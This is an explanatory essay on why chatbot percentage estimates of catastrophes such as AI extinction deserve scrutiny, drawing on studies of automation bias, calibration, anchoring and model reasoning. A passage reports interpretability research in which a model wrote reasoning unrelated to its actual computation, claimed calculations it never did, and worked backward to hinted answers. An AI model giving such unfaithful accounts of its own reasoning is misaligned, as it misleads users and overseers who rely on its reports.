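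People may also trust AI predictions for reasons that have little to do with machines. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), Eunhae Lee and colleagues gave 238 participants made-up predictions about their own behavior, attributed to AI, astrology or personality psychology. Participants who believed one kind tended to believe the others. Those with stronger paranormal beliefs, or more positive attitudes toward AI, rated the AI predictions as more valid and useful. The researchers found no evidence that more analytical thinkers were harder to convince.

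The correlation suggests that some people who accept an AI prediction are not evaluating the method behind it, since the methods of astrology and statistical modeling have nothing in common. But it could partly reflect people who give high ratings to everything. Predictions about oneself also have a special appeal that a forecast of nuclear war lacks.

Automation bias, another form of deference, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Psychologists first studied it in aviation. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with a computerized aid that alerted them to problems. The aid missed several events that the instruments showed clearly. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of these events, compared with 97% for those without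 it. Many also followed the aid when it gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted.

A reader of a chatbot's risk estimate can make both kinds of error. Accepting a baseless 10% is like following the aid's wrong instruction. Overlooking a danger because the chatbot's list left it out is like missing an event the aid didn't flag, and this second error is harder to notice. The reader is also worse off than the students in one respect, because no instrument shows the true probability.

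Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) describes two recent findings about language models. Researchers at Wharton found that users spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. They called this "cognitive surrender". Researchers at Princeton found that a popular chatbot's default behavior had much the same effect as giving users evidence for what they already thought, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth". People who already fear an AI disaster, or already dismiss the idea, may come away from a chatbot more certain without having learned anything.

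### Explanations and stated confidence

A chatbot usually gives reasons along with its number. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues studied how such reasons affect readers. They had language models answer questions with known answers, mostly multiple-choice, then showed people the models' explanations and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' actual accuracy and with the probability each model had assigned internally to its chosen answer.

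People who read the models' ordinary explanations thought the answers were more accurate than they were. The models' internal probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than people did, so some information about reliability wasn't reaching readers. Longer explanations raised people's confidence without making the answers more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the internal probabilities, people overestimated accuracy less and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

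The effect of length could easily carry over to forecasts, where detailed reasoning looks like evidence of careful work. A reader who agrees with the reasons for an estimate may accept the number too, even if the reasons show only that a risk exists. A reader might find all five considerations in the LessWrong reply sensible, but the difficulty of giving a machine human values supports an estimate of 5%, 30% or 80% equally well.

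On multiple-choice questions, researchers can check whether a model's internal probability matches how often the model is right, and then phrase the explanation accordingly. This remedy from Steyvers' experiments has no direct equivalent for catastrophes such as extinction, because researchers can't make that check.

In *As Confidence Aligns*, Jingshu Li and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which people made decisions with advice from an AI system that reported how confident it was. The participants' confidence in their own judgment moved toward the AI's, and the effect persisted after the AI stopped giving advice. The effect was weaker when participants learned immediately whether each decision had been correct. This is some of the closest evidence on how people respond to a machine's stated probabilities, though the figures expressed confidence in an answer, not the chance of a future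 event. If the effect extends to forecasts, readers could remain surer about the future after the conversation ends, with no feedback to correct them.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, found that the way most models worded their uncertainty was not a useful guide to how often they were right. They converted phrases such as "probably" and "I'm not entirely sure" into confidence scores and compared the scores with the accuracy of the answers. For GPT-5 mini, the average gap was 48 percentage points on a set of difficult factual questions. Telling the model to hedge when it was unsure reduced the gap to 34 points. OpenAI has released several generations of models since, and newer ones may do better.

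### How chatbots rank against other sources

Surveys give a rough idea of how much the public trusts chatbots outside the laboratory. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 British adults. Respondents rated their trust in the accuracy of six sources, each on two of six topics.

Between 63% and 71% of respondents trusted chatbots at least somewhat on elections, public services, climate change, legal matters and health, and 38% did on personal relationships. Chatbots generally ranked below experts, online search, and friends and family, but above newspapers and television, and well above social media. On climate change, the topic closest to a global catastrophe, 70% trusted chatbots at least somewhat and 24% very much, and chatbots ranked above friends and family.

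So the British public does not trust chatbots without question, and people who see both a chatbot's estimate of a catastrophe and an expert's will probably favor the expert's. But many see only the chatbot's, because it takes seconds to get, and Enock and Margetts point out that people may consult a convenient source they trust enough instead of one they trust more. Chatbots' ranking above newspapers is also striking, because journalists are the people most likely to tell the public where a figure came from.

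Regular use was by far the strongest predictor of trust. The odds that weekly users trusted a chatbot's information were 3.3 to 4.5 times those of other respondents, depending on the topic. A survey can't show whether use or trust came first, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Dietvorst's findings, even though weekly users have had more opportunities to see chatbots make mistakes. People who trust chatbots are more likely to use them, and those who lost confidence after an error may have stopped. Many users also never check the answers, so they may have missed some of the errors.

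The sample probably overstates public enthusiasm. Enock and Margetts recruited it through Prolific, a website whose members volunteer for paid studies, and 93% of respondents had used a language model, compared with 58% of the public in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC. The questions also did not cover forecasts, and someone who trusts a chatbot to explain how to register to vote might not trust its estimate of the odds of nuclear war.

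### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

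Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that an analyst at Special Operations Command questioned a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly drew on public information and classified intercepts to identify the cargo. The analyst then had AI write up the answer in the format of an ordinary intelligence report, which apparently made it look like the military's conventional work. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

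CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, did not immediately reply, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). An official investigation might change some of the details.

The case shows that trained people can rely on a machine's output even when the stakes are very high, which suggests that a grave subject isn't enough to make readers careful. But no published account mentions a percentage, so the case is not evidence that numbers mislead. The machine's output was a factual claim about a cargo, and people found the error by comparing it with the original intelligence. A chatbot's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction can't be checked against the facts in this way.

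The analyst trusted a machine, but officers further along may have trusted what looked like a colleague's work. If so, the AI's involvement mattered because they couldn't see it. Likewise, when someone copies a chatbot's catastrophe estimate into a briefing or an article, readers may credit it to the author's own research. According to Schuler, CNN found that the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

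### What reduces over-reliance

Simple changes in wording can make people more careful with an AI system's answers. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", participants were less confident in it, agreed with it less often, and answered more questions correctly. They seemed to improve because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

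Gaertig and Simmons found that people thought less of a human adviser who was "not sure" but did not mind one who gave a range or a numerical probability. A chatbot's range of "30-50%" therefore probably does little to discourage people from relying on the estimate. A plain statement that the estimate is rough and intuitive should do more, provided people repeat it when they quote the number.

Feedback on a system's accuracy also reduces people's trust in it, as the experiments by Dietvorst and by Li show. It can reduce trust too much, since Dietvorst's participants abandoned a model that outperformed them. For catastrophes, the only feedback available is how the system's forecasts of other events turned out, which a reader would have to look up.

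Another approach is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary AI explanations with designs such as one that required users to make their own decision first. These designs reduced over-reliance, but participants liked the most effective ones least. Anyone can do the same with a chatbot by writing down their own estimate before asking for one.

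Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. This is useful when the algorithm is good, but a chatbot will often revise its estimate just because a user objects. Someone who has argued the estimate down from 30% to 20% may trust the new figure more, even though the change wasn't based on any new evidence.

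### When reliance is justified

People rely on a machine too much only if they trust it more than its accuracy justifies, and in many areas they rely on machines too little. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies of predictions about human health and behavior, in which algorithms were on average about 10% more accurate than people. Those algorithms were mostly formulas that researchers could test on many known outcomes.

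Language models can improve people's forecasts too. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant. One assistant followed a prompt based on the methods of superforecasters, people chosen for unusually accurate predictions in past tournaments. Another was told to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had an older, weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts. Participants with either stronger assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group.

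Oddly, the assistant with bad instructions helped almost as much. One question was an outlier, and without it the improvement was 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the bad one. The control assistant was less capable and couldn't offer a number, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of discussing a question with a good model from the benefit of seeing its estimate. If discussion accounts for much of the gain, people could learn more about a catastrophe by going through a chatbot's arguments than by adopting its percentage.

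## How does a chatbot produce a percentage?

A chatbot writes a percentage the same way it writes the rest of its reply, one short piece of text at a time. Each piece depends on all the text before it, including the user's question, the developer's hidden instructions and any web pages the chatbot has looked up. A change in any of this text can therefore change the percentage, even if the danger is the same.

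### From question to digits

The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of calculation. These calculations produce a score for every token in the program's vocabulary, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

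Suppose a user asks for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the reply so far is "I would put it at about". The table gives an invented distribution for the next token, simplified to three options.

| Next token | Probability of writing it | Probability at a temperature of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "5" | 40% | 46% |
| "10" | 35% | 36% |
| "20" | 25% | 18% |

The 35% in the middle row is a token probability, the chance that the program writes "10" next. If it does, the user reads a stated probability of 10%. The 35% does not measure whether 10% is a good estimate of the chance of extinction. Further training might raise the token probability of "10" to 99%, and nearly every user would then read "10%", but the chance of extinction would be the same.

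With the probabilities in the first column, two users who asked the same question would get different figures about two-thirds of the time (1 − 0.40² − 0.35² − 0.25² = 0.655). The figures also depend on a setting called temperature, *T*. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures make the most likely token even more likely. Near zero, every user would read "5%", even though that token's probability was only 40% before rescaling.

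The program writes a range such as "30-50%" by sampling one piece at a time. It has already written "30-" when it chooses "50", so it picks an upper figure that plausibly follows the lower one. This process doesn't require the program to estimate the margin of error.

Real models can give much more consistent answers than the invented one, at least when the prompt is detailed. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), researchers asked a model for the same forecast three times for each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variance came from differences between the survey responses, and the rest came from repeating the request. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), researchers ran a forecasting system repeatedly on 50 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The standard deviation between runs averaged about 4 percentage points. That is small for a forecast near 50% but would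 be large for one near 5%, and the average doesn't show whether low forecasts vary less.

Consistent estimates also aren't evidence of accuracy, because a model that had picked up one popular figure from its training text would repeat it just as reliably.

### Training text, later training and round numbers

Training adjusts the program until it predicts real text well, so it becomes more likely to write figures that people have written in similar contexts. The web contains many human estimates of the odds of an AI catastrophe, such as Hinton's 10% to 20%. A chatbot that gives a figure in that range could simply be repeating them. Outsiders usually can't confirm this, because companies rarely publish their training text in full.

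A chatbot's estimate can be useful when it repeats informed opinion, but it is a mistake to count it as a second opinion. Someone who reads Hinton's estimate in a newspaper and then gets a similar one from a chatbot may feel that two sources agree, when the chatbot's figure may have come from Hinton's.

After this initial stage, people or other models compare the program's replies, and developers train it further to produce more replies like the preferred ones. Human raters can judge whether a reply about extinction is clear and suitably cautious, but they can't judge whether its probability is right. This stage can therefore change whether the chatbot gives a number and how many caveats it includes, without adding any evidence about the danger.

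Later training can also change how models respond to irrelevant details. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) cites one study in which human-like errors in earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT, and another in which training models to follow instructions introduced biases that the original versions lacked. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) traces how irrelevant numbers influence the judgments of several small models, and reports signs that later training changes which internal pathways matter most.

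Models also have a strong tendency to write round numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. GPT-5.2's most common rating was 95, and it was right on 85% of the questions where it gave that rating. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those.

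The habit could matter a lot for rare events, where 5% is five times as likely as 1%. But Dai and Wang studied confidence in answers, which is usually high, so their results don't show how models round small probabilities. Models can write small ones. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked GPT-6.1 Sol how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club, and it wrote 2%. When Jhang asked for five estimates with weights, they ranged from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%.

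### Numbers already in the conversation

Any number in the prompt can influence the number in the reply, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Researchers can sometimes observe anchoring before the model writes anything, in the probabilities it assigns to different numerical answers. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) describes a way to measure how these probabilities shift when a high number replaces a low one in the question.

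Jhang tested anchoring in current models with 50 factual questions about quantities. Before each question, the prompt mentioned a number that was either 1.5 times the true answer or the true answer divided by 1.5, and described it as the output of an unrelated random-number generator. The high number was 2.25 times the low one, so a model's estimates would differ by that same factor if it followed the numbers completely and would not differ at all if it ignored them.

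The small model Qwen3-8B followed them almost completely, with estimates about 2.15 times as large. For gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, the estimates differed by only about 3%. The effects on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were also small on average.

These results are reassuring about the stronger models, but they may not apply to estimates of catastrophe. In a preliminary round, GPT-6.1 Sol answered so many questions correctly that Jhang dropped the formal tests of its anchoring and only described the results. A random number should not change a model's answer when the model can recall the correct figure, such as the length of a river. Nobody knows the chance of extinction, so a model has no correct figure to recall.

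Kraishan found more anchoring in seven somewhat older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The models read pairs of management scenarios that differed only in a detail that should make no difference, such as an irrelevant number, and chose an option on a numbered scale for each. Kraishan tested six human biases this way, and anchoring was the only one that moved the models in the same direction as people. The effect was large but was measured in only five scenarios. A one-line instruction to restate every number before answering reduced anchoring in all five, but with so few scenarios this could be chance (p = 0.057).

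Studies of anchoring in models often disagree, partly because researchers can test it in many ways. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) combined nine models with different prompts, anchors, questions and rules for discarding extreme answers to produce 2,430 versions of the experiment. These versions can lead to different conclusions about whether models anchor.

An anchor is sometimes relevant. If a user writes that Hinton puts the risk at 10% to 20% and asks the chatbot for an estimate, a reply near that range may be reasonable, because Hinton's opinion is some evidence. But the user can't treat that estimate as an independent check on his.

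### The wording of the request

Asking for the same information in a different form can change the answer a lot. Jhang measured this with two kinds of problems that have known answers. In the first, the model had to update a probability given new evidence. For example, if 10% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, someone who tests positive has a 50% chance of having the disease. In the second, the model had to combine the success rates of two groups of different sizes. The table shows the average error of four models, in percentage points.

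| Request | Updating on evidence | Combining two groups |
|---|---|---|
| One number | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| Arithmetic first, then a number | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates, averaged | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

Asking a chatbot for several weighted estimates instead of a single figure makes its reply look more careful, but can make it more or less accurate. The error was twice as large on one kind of problem and much smaller on another. In an earlier stage of the research, Jhang told models that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one moved gpt-oss-120b about 11 points further from 100%, but brought Claude Sonnet 5.5 about 4 points closer. No single way of asking was best for every task and model, and for extinction there is no correct answer that would show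 which one to use.

Token probabilities also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026), five small open models answered factual questions from four collections. Each model wrote its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. The token probability of that same guess averaged 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the instruction that had originally produced it.

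Much of this gap probably has little to do with knowledge. After a bare question, a model may tend to reply in a full sentence, which makes a one-word answer unlikely as text even if the sentence would contain the same answer. The answers were the same each time, but the lower figure was too low as an estimate of the chance of being right in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and collection, and the higher figure was too high in all 20.

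Kim and Kang also supplied answers and asked the models only for the probability that each was correct. On one collection, the models gave correct answers a probability 11 points higher when they were in the standard form than when they used another accepted name. Across the collections, correct answers scored only about 6 points higher than plausible wrong ones, so the choice of name could affect the probability more than whether the answer was correct. These models had 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable values set in training), far fewer than the leading chatbots are thought to have. Kim and Kang confirmed the effect of context on token probabilities in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but did not test commercial ones.

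Dai and Wang found that the scale also affects models' confidence ratings. The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on the usual 0 to 100. On a scale of 60 to 100, the models still gave figures near the top instead of using the whole range.

### What reasoning adds

Many chatbots now write out long reasoning before they answer, though the user may see only a summary. The reasoning consists of tokens like any other text, and the program uses all of them to predict what comes next, so it can write down an intermediate result and build on it. This helps with problems that take several steps. In Jhang's experiment, doing the arithmetic first cut the average error on the updating problems from 5 points to less than 1.

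Those problems contained every number the models needed, but a question about extinction contains none, so the model has to supply them. Suppose it writes that superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving this century, that people would then have a 40% chance of losing control of it, and that loss of control would lead to extinction 25% of the time. Multiplying these invented figures gives 5%. The reasoning makes the multiplication reliable, but the model produced each of the three inputs the same way it would have produced a single number without reasoning.

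More reasoning doesn't reliably remove the influence of irrelevant details either. Kraishan compared reasoning models with similar models that answered directly, and varied how much reasoning the models could do. The reasoning models were no less biased, and no model became reliably less biased as it wrote more. The experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from much longer reasoning, because the models often stopped early. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 tokens when it could have used 8,192.

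### Does the reasoning describe the process?

Written reasoning can be useful and still give a false account of where an answer came from. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers traced the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku used for simple tasks, including adding 36 and 59. The model used two routes at once. One estimated the approximate sum (about 92, according to the fuller account on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread), and the other worked out that the last digit had to be 5. Together they gave 95.

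When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but learned to do arithmetic separately, through training that rewarded correct predictions. A chatbot could likewise learn from human writing how forecasters explain their estimates without learning to produce estimates that way.

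The explanation in the addition example came after the answer, but reasoning written beforehand can be misleading too. When asked for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't work out, Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When the prompt suggested an answer, the model sometimes worked backward and wrote steps that led to it. But when it found the square root of 0.64, its internal steps matched the written ones.

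Anthropic points out that its method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, so a step the researchers can't find may still have happened. The model is also old by now. But other researchers have reached similar conclusions without looking inside models. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models often followed a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning. It also cites evidence that models can keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

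According to the same review, reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. If a reply estimates the chance of a catastrophe by multiplying several awkward numbers, the written steps probably produced the result. But if it lists considerations for and against and then gives 10%, the model could have arrived at 10% without them, and readers can't tell from the text whether it did.

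Reasoning models also often fail to express accurately how confident they are. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on five sets of difficult questions, comparing how confident each step of a model's reasoning sounded with three measures of the model's internal confidence. The match was poor, and training models to reason did not in itself improve it. Prompts that had helped other models' wording match their internal confidence mostly failed with these models.

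One of the models, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters, correctly answered 63% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and its reasoning scored 0.83 for confident wording on a scale from 0 to 1. On a much harder set it answered only 6% correctly, but its confidence score fell only to 0.68. The comparison is rough because an argument can reach a wrong answer even if many of its steps are correct.

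Gani and colleagues also found that their three measures of internal confidence gave different values for the same reasoning. For another model, QwQ-32B, the averages on the hardest questions were 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70. A claim that a model is "internally 80% sure" therefore depends on which measure the researchers chose.

### What models register about their own uncertainty

A model's confidence can still be informative. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that the probabilities models assigned to their answers could be well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

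In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied how Google's Gemma 3 27B rates its confidence in answers to trivia questions. They found that the model evaluates its answer right after writing it, before it reaches the point of stating its confidence. To confirm this, they copied the model's internal state just after the answer from a question on which it had reported low confidence into its processing of one on which it had reported high confidence. The reported confidence fell, although the second question and its answer were unchanged.

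This internal judgment contained information that the answer's token probabilities did not. So a model's stated confidence can reflect an evaluation of the answer, not only how probable its words were. The researchers all work for Google DeepMind, which makes Gemma, but they also found supporting evidence in two models from other companies.

Larger models' stated confidence can be quite informative. In Dai and Wang's experiment, a randomly chosen right answer from GPT-5.2 had an 88% chance of having a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, even though the model often gave a rating of 95. Random ratings would give 50%.

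Smaller models seem to have more trouble putting the information into words. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), which focuses on a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma, cites a study that used the same kind of score. In that study, simple classifiers trained on models' internal states reached 60% to 80% on questions where the models' stated confidence was hardly better than chance. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models on six kinds of task. Stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.086 with signals from the models' internal states and behavior, though those signals agreed moderately with each other in most cases.

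Training can make a model's wording better reflect how consistent its answers are. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, sampled several answers to each question and measured how often the answers contradicted one another. They then trained models to choose words such as "possibly" and "very likely" to match that consistency. Their faithfulness score is 1 when wording and consistency match perfectly and 0.5 when they are unrelated. Three small models scored 0.52 or 0.53 before training and between 0.71 and 0.79 after the more successful of the training methods. The models' accuracy hardly changed, so they had become better at reporting uncertainty without learning more facts.

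### Confidence in a fact and the chance of an event

A model that can judge its own answers may not be able to judge the odds of a disaster, although the two tasks can look identical. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) describes two ways to get a forecast from a model. One asks it to rate the likelihood of an event from 1 to 10. The other asks for a "Yes" or "No" and reads the forecast from the token probabilities. If a model gives "No" a probability of 90% when asked whether a nuclear war will happen by 2036, we can read that as a 10% chance of war. This token probability is at least about the right event, unlike the 35% chance of writing "10" in the invented table.

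A model's percentage can be reliable for an established fact because the answer usually appears in its training text, often many times and in many forms. If the model has learned the answer well, its responses tend to agree with one another, and its internal state differs from when it is guessing. These signs reflect how well the model has learned something people already know, and they go with correct answers because widely repeated claims are mostly true.

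No training text contains the outcome of an event that hasn't happened, so the same signs can show only how well the model has learned what people say about it. If someone asks what odds Hinton has given for an AI catastrophe, a model may be very confident that the answer is 10% to 20%, and it would be right, but that confidence has no bearing on whether the catastrophe will happen. Similarly, a model that names the same capital city 100 times has probably learned the capital, but giving a 10% chance of extinction 100 times shows only that its answers are consistent.

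Like a person's estimate, the chatbot's 10% doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. If a user asks how confident the chatbot is in that figure, it generates a second number in the same way as the first.

Familiarity with a subject may make a chatbot more likely to give an answer it doesn't know. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku tended by default to reply that it couldn't answer, and that recognizing a well-known name suppressed this tendency. When they asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write, but for a less familiar researcher it replied that it didn't know. If later models work in a similar way, a chatbot may give odds for the end of humanity because people have written so much about it, even though none of them knows the answer.

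## What would count as computing a probability?

People who ask whether a chatbot computed the odds of a catastrophe want to know whether it calculated a probability from facts or assumptions about the danger. In a trivial sense, a language model computes every percentage it gives, because it performs billions of multiplications to select the next piece of text, such as "10%".

The five requirements below are one proposed way to decide what counts as computing a probability. They are based on what scientists and engineers ordinarily expect of a calculation, but they are not an established standard.

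1. The event and the time span have clear enough definitions that two people would later agree on whether it happened.
2. The answer states its inputs and where each one came from.
3. An operation, such as a formula or a program, turns the inputs into the output.
4. The output changes when the inputs change.
5. Another person who follows the same steps gets the same result, or nearly the same if the method involves chance.

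The event needs a definition because "harm" with no date covers too many outcomes for anyone to calculate its probability. The sources of the inputs matter because the result can't be more reliable than the inputs.

We need to check that the output responds to the inputs, because a reply can list an input and then leave it out of the calculation. On the AI Roundtable, a website run by the company Opper that puts one question to many language models, a user asked roughly fifty models to build their own mathematical model of the risk from AI and report its output. A version of Grok 4.20 assumed that AI capabilities grow by 10% a year, then calculated (1 − 0.5) × (0.3 + 0.2) = 25%. The formula doesn't include the growth rate, so changing that rate would not change the result.

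*XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* reports the results of running a model from the research group Epoch AI with different inputs. The model projects when transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) will arrive. It gave a 70% chance of arrival by 2050 with Epoch's own inputs, 38% with inputs from superforecasters, and 49% with inputs from experts. The biggest visible difference in the inputs is spending, which Epoch assumed would grow by 34% to 91% a year and the superforecasters by 6% to 11%. The model draws random numbers, so results vary slightly between runs, and the paper reports averages of five runs. None of these figures is the chance of a catastrophe, and the model may be wrong, but a reader can now compare the assumed growth with what companies actually spent.

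### Five kinds of answer

The percentages that AI systems give fall into roughly five kinds, and each calls for different evidence.

| Kind of answer | Evidence that an answer belongs here |
|---|---|
| Repeated published figure | The reply cites an earlier source, and that source gives the same number for the same event |
| Unexplained judgment | The reply gives no inputs, or gives reasons that would fit many other numbers equally well |
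| Formula with invented inputs | The formula produces the stated result, but nobody can trace the inputs to data |
| Estimate from data | The reader can open the data and repeat the calculation, by hand or by running the code |
| Forecast from a tested procedure | The developers describe a fixed procedure and publish its scores on many resolved questions |

When an AI system's reply cites nobody, a match between its estimate and a published one is weak evidence that the system repeated it. Prominent people's estimates of AI doom range from 0% to 99.99%, so almost any figure will match someone's. The Claude reply on LessWrong, which gave an estimate of 30–50%, is probably best classed as an unexplained judgment, because its reasons didn't lead to any particular number.

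An estimate from data can be simple. No country used a nuclear weapon in war in the 80 years from 1946 to 2025. Suppose the chance of such use is the same every year, and that before looking at the record we treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* years without any use, a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the chance of at least one use in the next *m* years as *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). For ten years this is 10/91, or 11%. A chatbot could do this calculation and anyone could check it, but the estimate is crude. Another common starting assumption, which gives more weight to very low and very high annual chances, cuts the result to about 6%, and neither version accounts for changes since 1946.

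If a chatbot used a program to compute a probability, the evidence is the program, its data and its output. Many chatbots can run code, and their interfaces often show the code and the result separately from the reply. A user can copy the code and run it elsewhere. If the program draws random numbers, it should record the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, so that a second run makes the same draws. A statement in the reply that a simulation took place is not evidence of one, because the model can write that whether or not any code ran.

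These kinds are not ranked from worst to best. A forecast from a tested procedure may involve no calculation about the event, and an estimate from data can be badly wrong if the future is unlike the period the data cover.

### A hazard rate for AI catastrophe

Most replies in the Opper poll are formulas with invented inputs, partly because the user asked for that. The user told the models to make their own estimate for every input, not to use other people's p(doom) figures, and not to adjust the result afterward. One of the clearer replies came from a model called Trinity Large Thinking.

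It treated the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks) as a random event with a rate of 0.15 a year. It then put the chance that a deployed system would fail at 0.015, the product of 0.3 for insufficient alignment research, 0.2 for unpredictable hardware and 0.25 for malicious use. Finally, it gave a failure a 0.5 chance of becoming a global catastrophe.

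Annual hazard = 0.15 × 0.015 × 0.5 = 0.001125

Chance over 100 years = 1 − exp(−0.001125 × 100) = 1 − exp(−0.1125) ≈ 10.6%

Here exp(−*x*) is the chance that a random event never happens when we expect it *x* times on average. The arithmetic is right, another person can repeat it, and changing an input changes the result.

The reply gives little support for its inputs. For the rate of 0.15, it mentions historical rates of technological breakthroughs but doesn't list or count any. It gives no data for the other numbers. Tripling each of the three factors in the hazard, with the last capped at 1 because it is a probability, would give about 87%. Dividing each by three would give about 0.4%. Nothing in the reply shows that 0.15, 0.015 and 0.5 are better than either alternative.

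The formula is also questionable, even with these inputs. A rate of 0.15 a year over 100 years means that AGI "arrives" 15 times on average, with a new chance of disaster each time. But the reply introduces 0.15 as the rate at which people first achieve AGI, which can happen only once. The formula also multiplies the probabilities of the three causes of failure, so a system fails only if alignment research is insufficient, the hardware is unpredictable and someone misuses the system. It is at least as natural to assume that any one of these is enough, in which case the chance of failure is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.58.

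| | Failure needs all three causes | Any one cause is enough |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives once | 0.75% | 29% |
| AGI arrives 15 times on average | 10.6% | 98.7% |

All four results come from the same inputs. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning made a similar choice in the other direction. It put the chance of successful alignment at 0.449 and of successful containment at 0.455. It then assumed that humanity survives only if both succeed, which gives a 79.6% chance of catastrophe. If either were enough for survival, the same numbers would give 30%.

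Trinity's reply also includes a margin of error. It puts errors of ±0.1 on each of the three causes and ±0.05 on the rate, and gives a 95% interval of about 5% to 15%. This doesn't follow. With all four inputs at their lowest stated values the formula gives 1.5%, and with all at their highest it gives 34%. A 95% interval should be narrower than that, since the errors are unlikely to line up. The usual approximation for independent errors adds the squares of the relative errors and takes the square root:

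√(0.33² + 0.5² + 0.4² + 0.33²) ≈ 0.80

If the stated errors are 95% limits, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.1125, plus or minus 80%, and the 95% interval for the probability runs from about 2% to 18%. If they are standard errors, the interval is wider. The reply also gives no error for the 0.5, although that number has no more support than the others.

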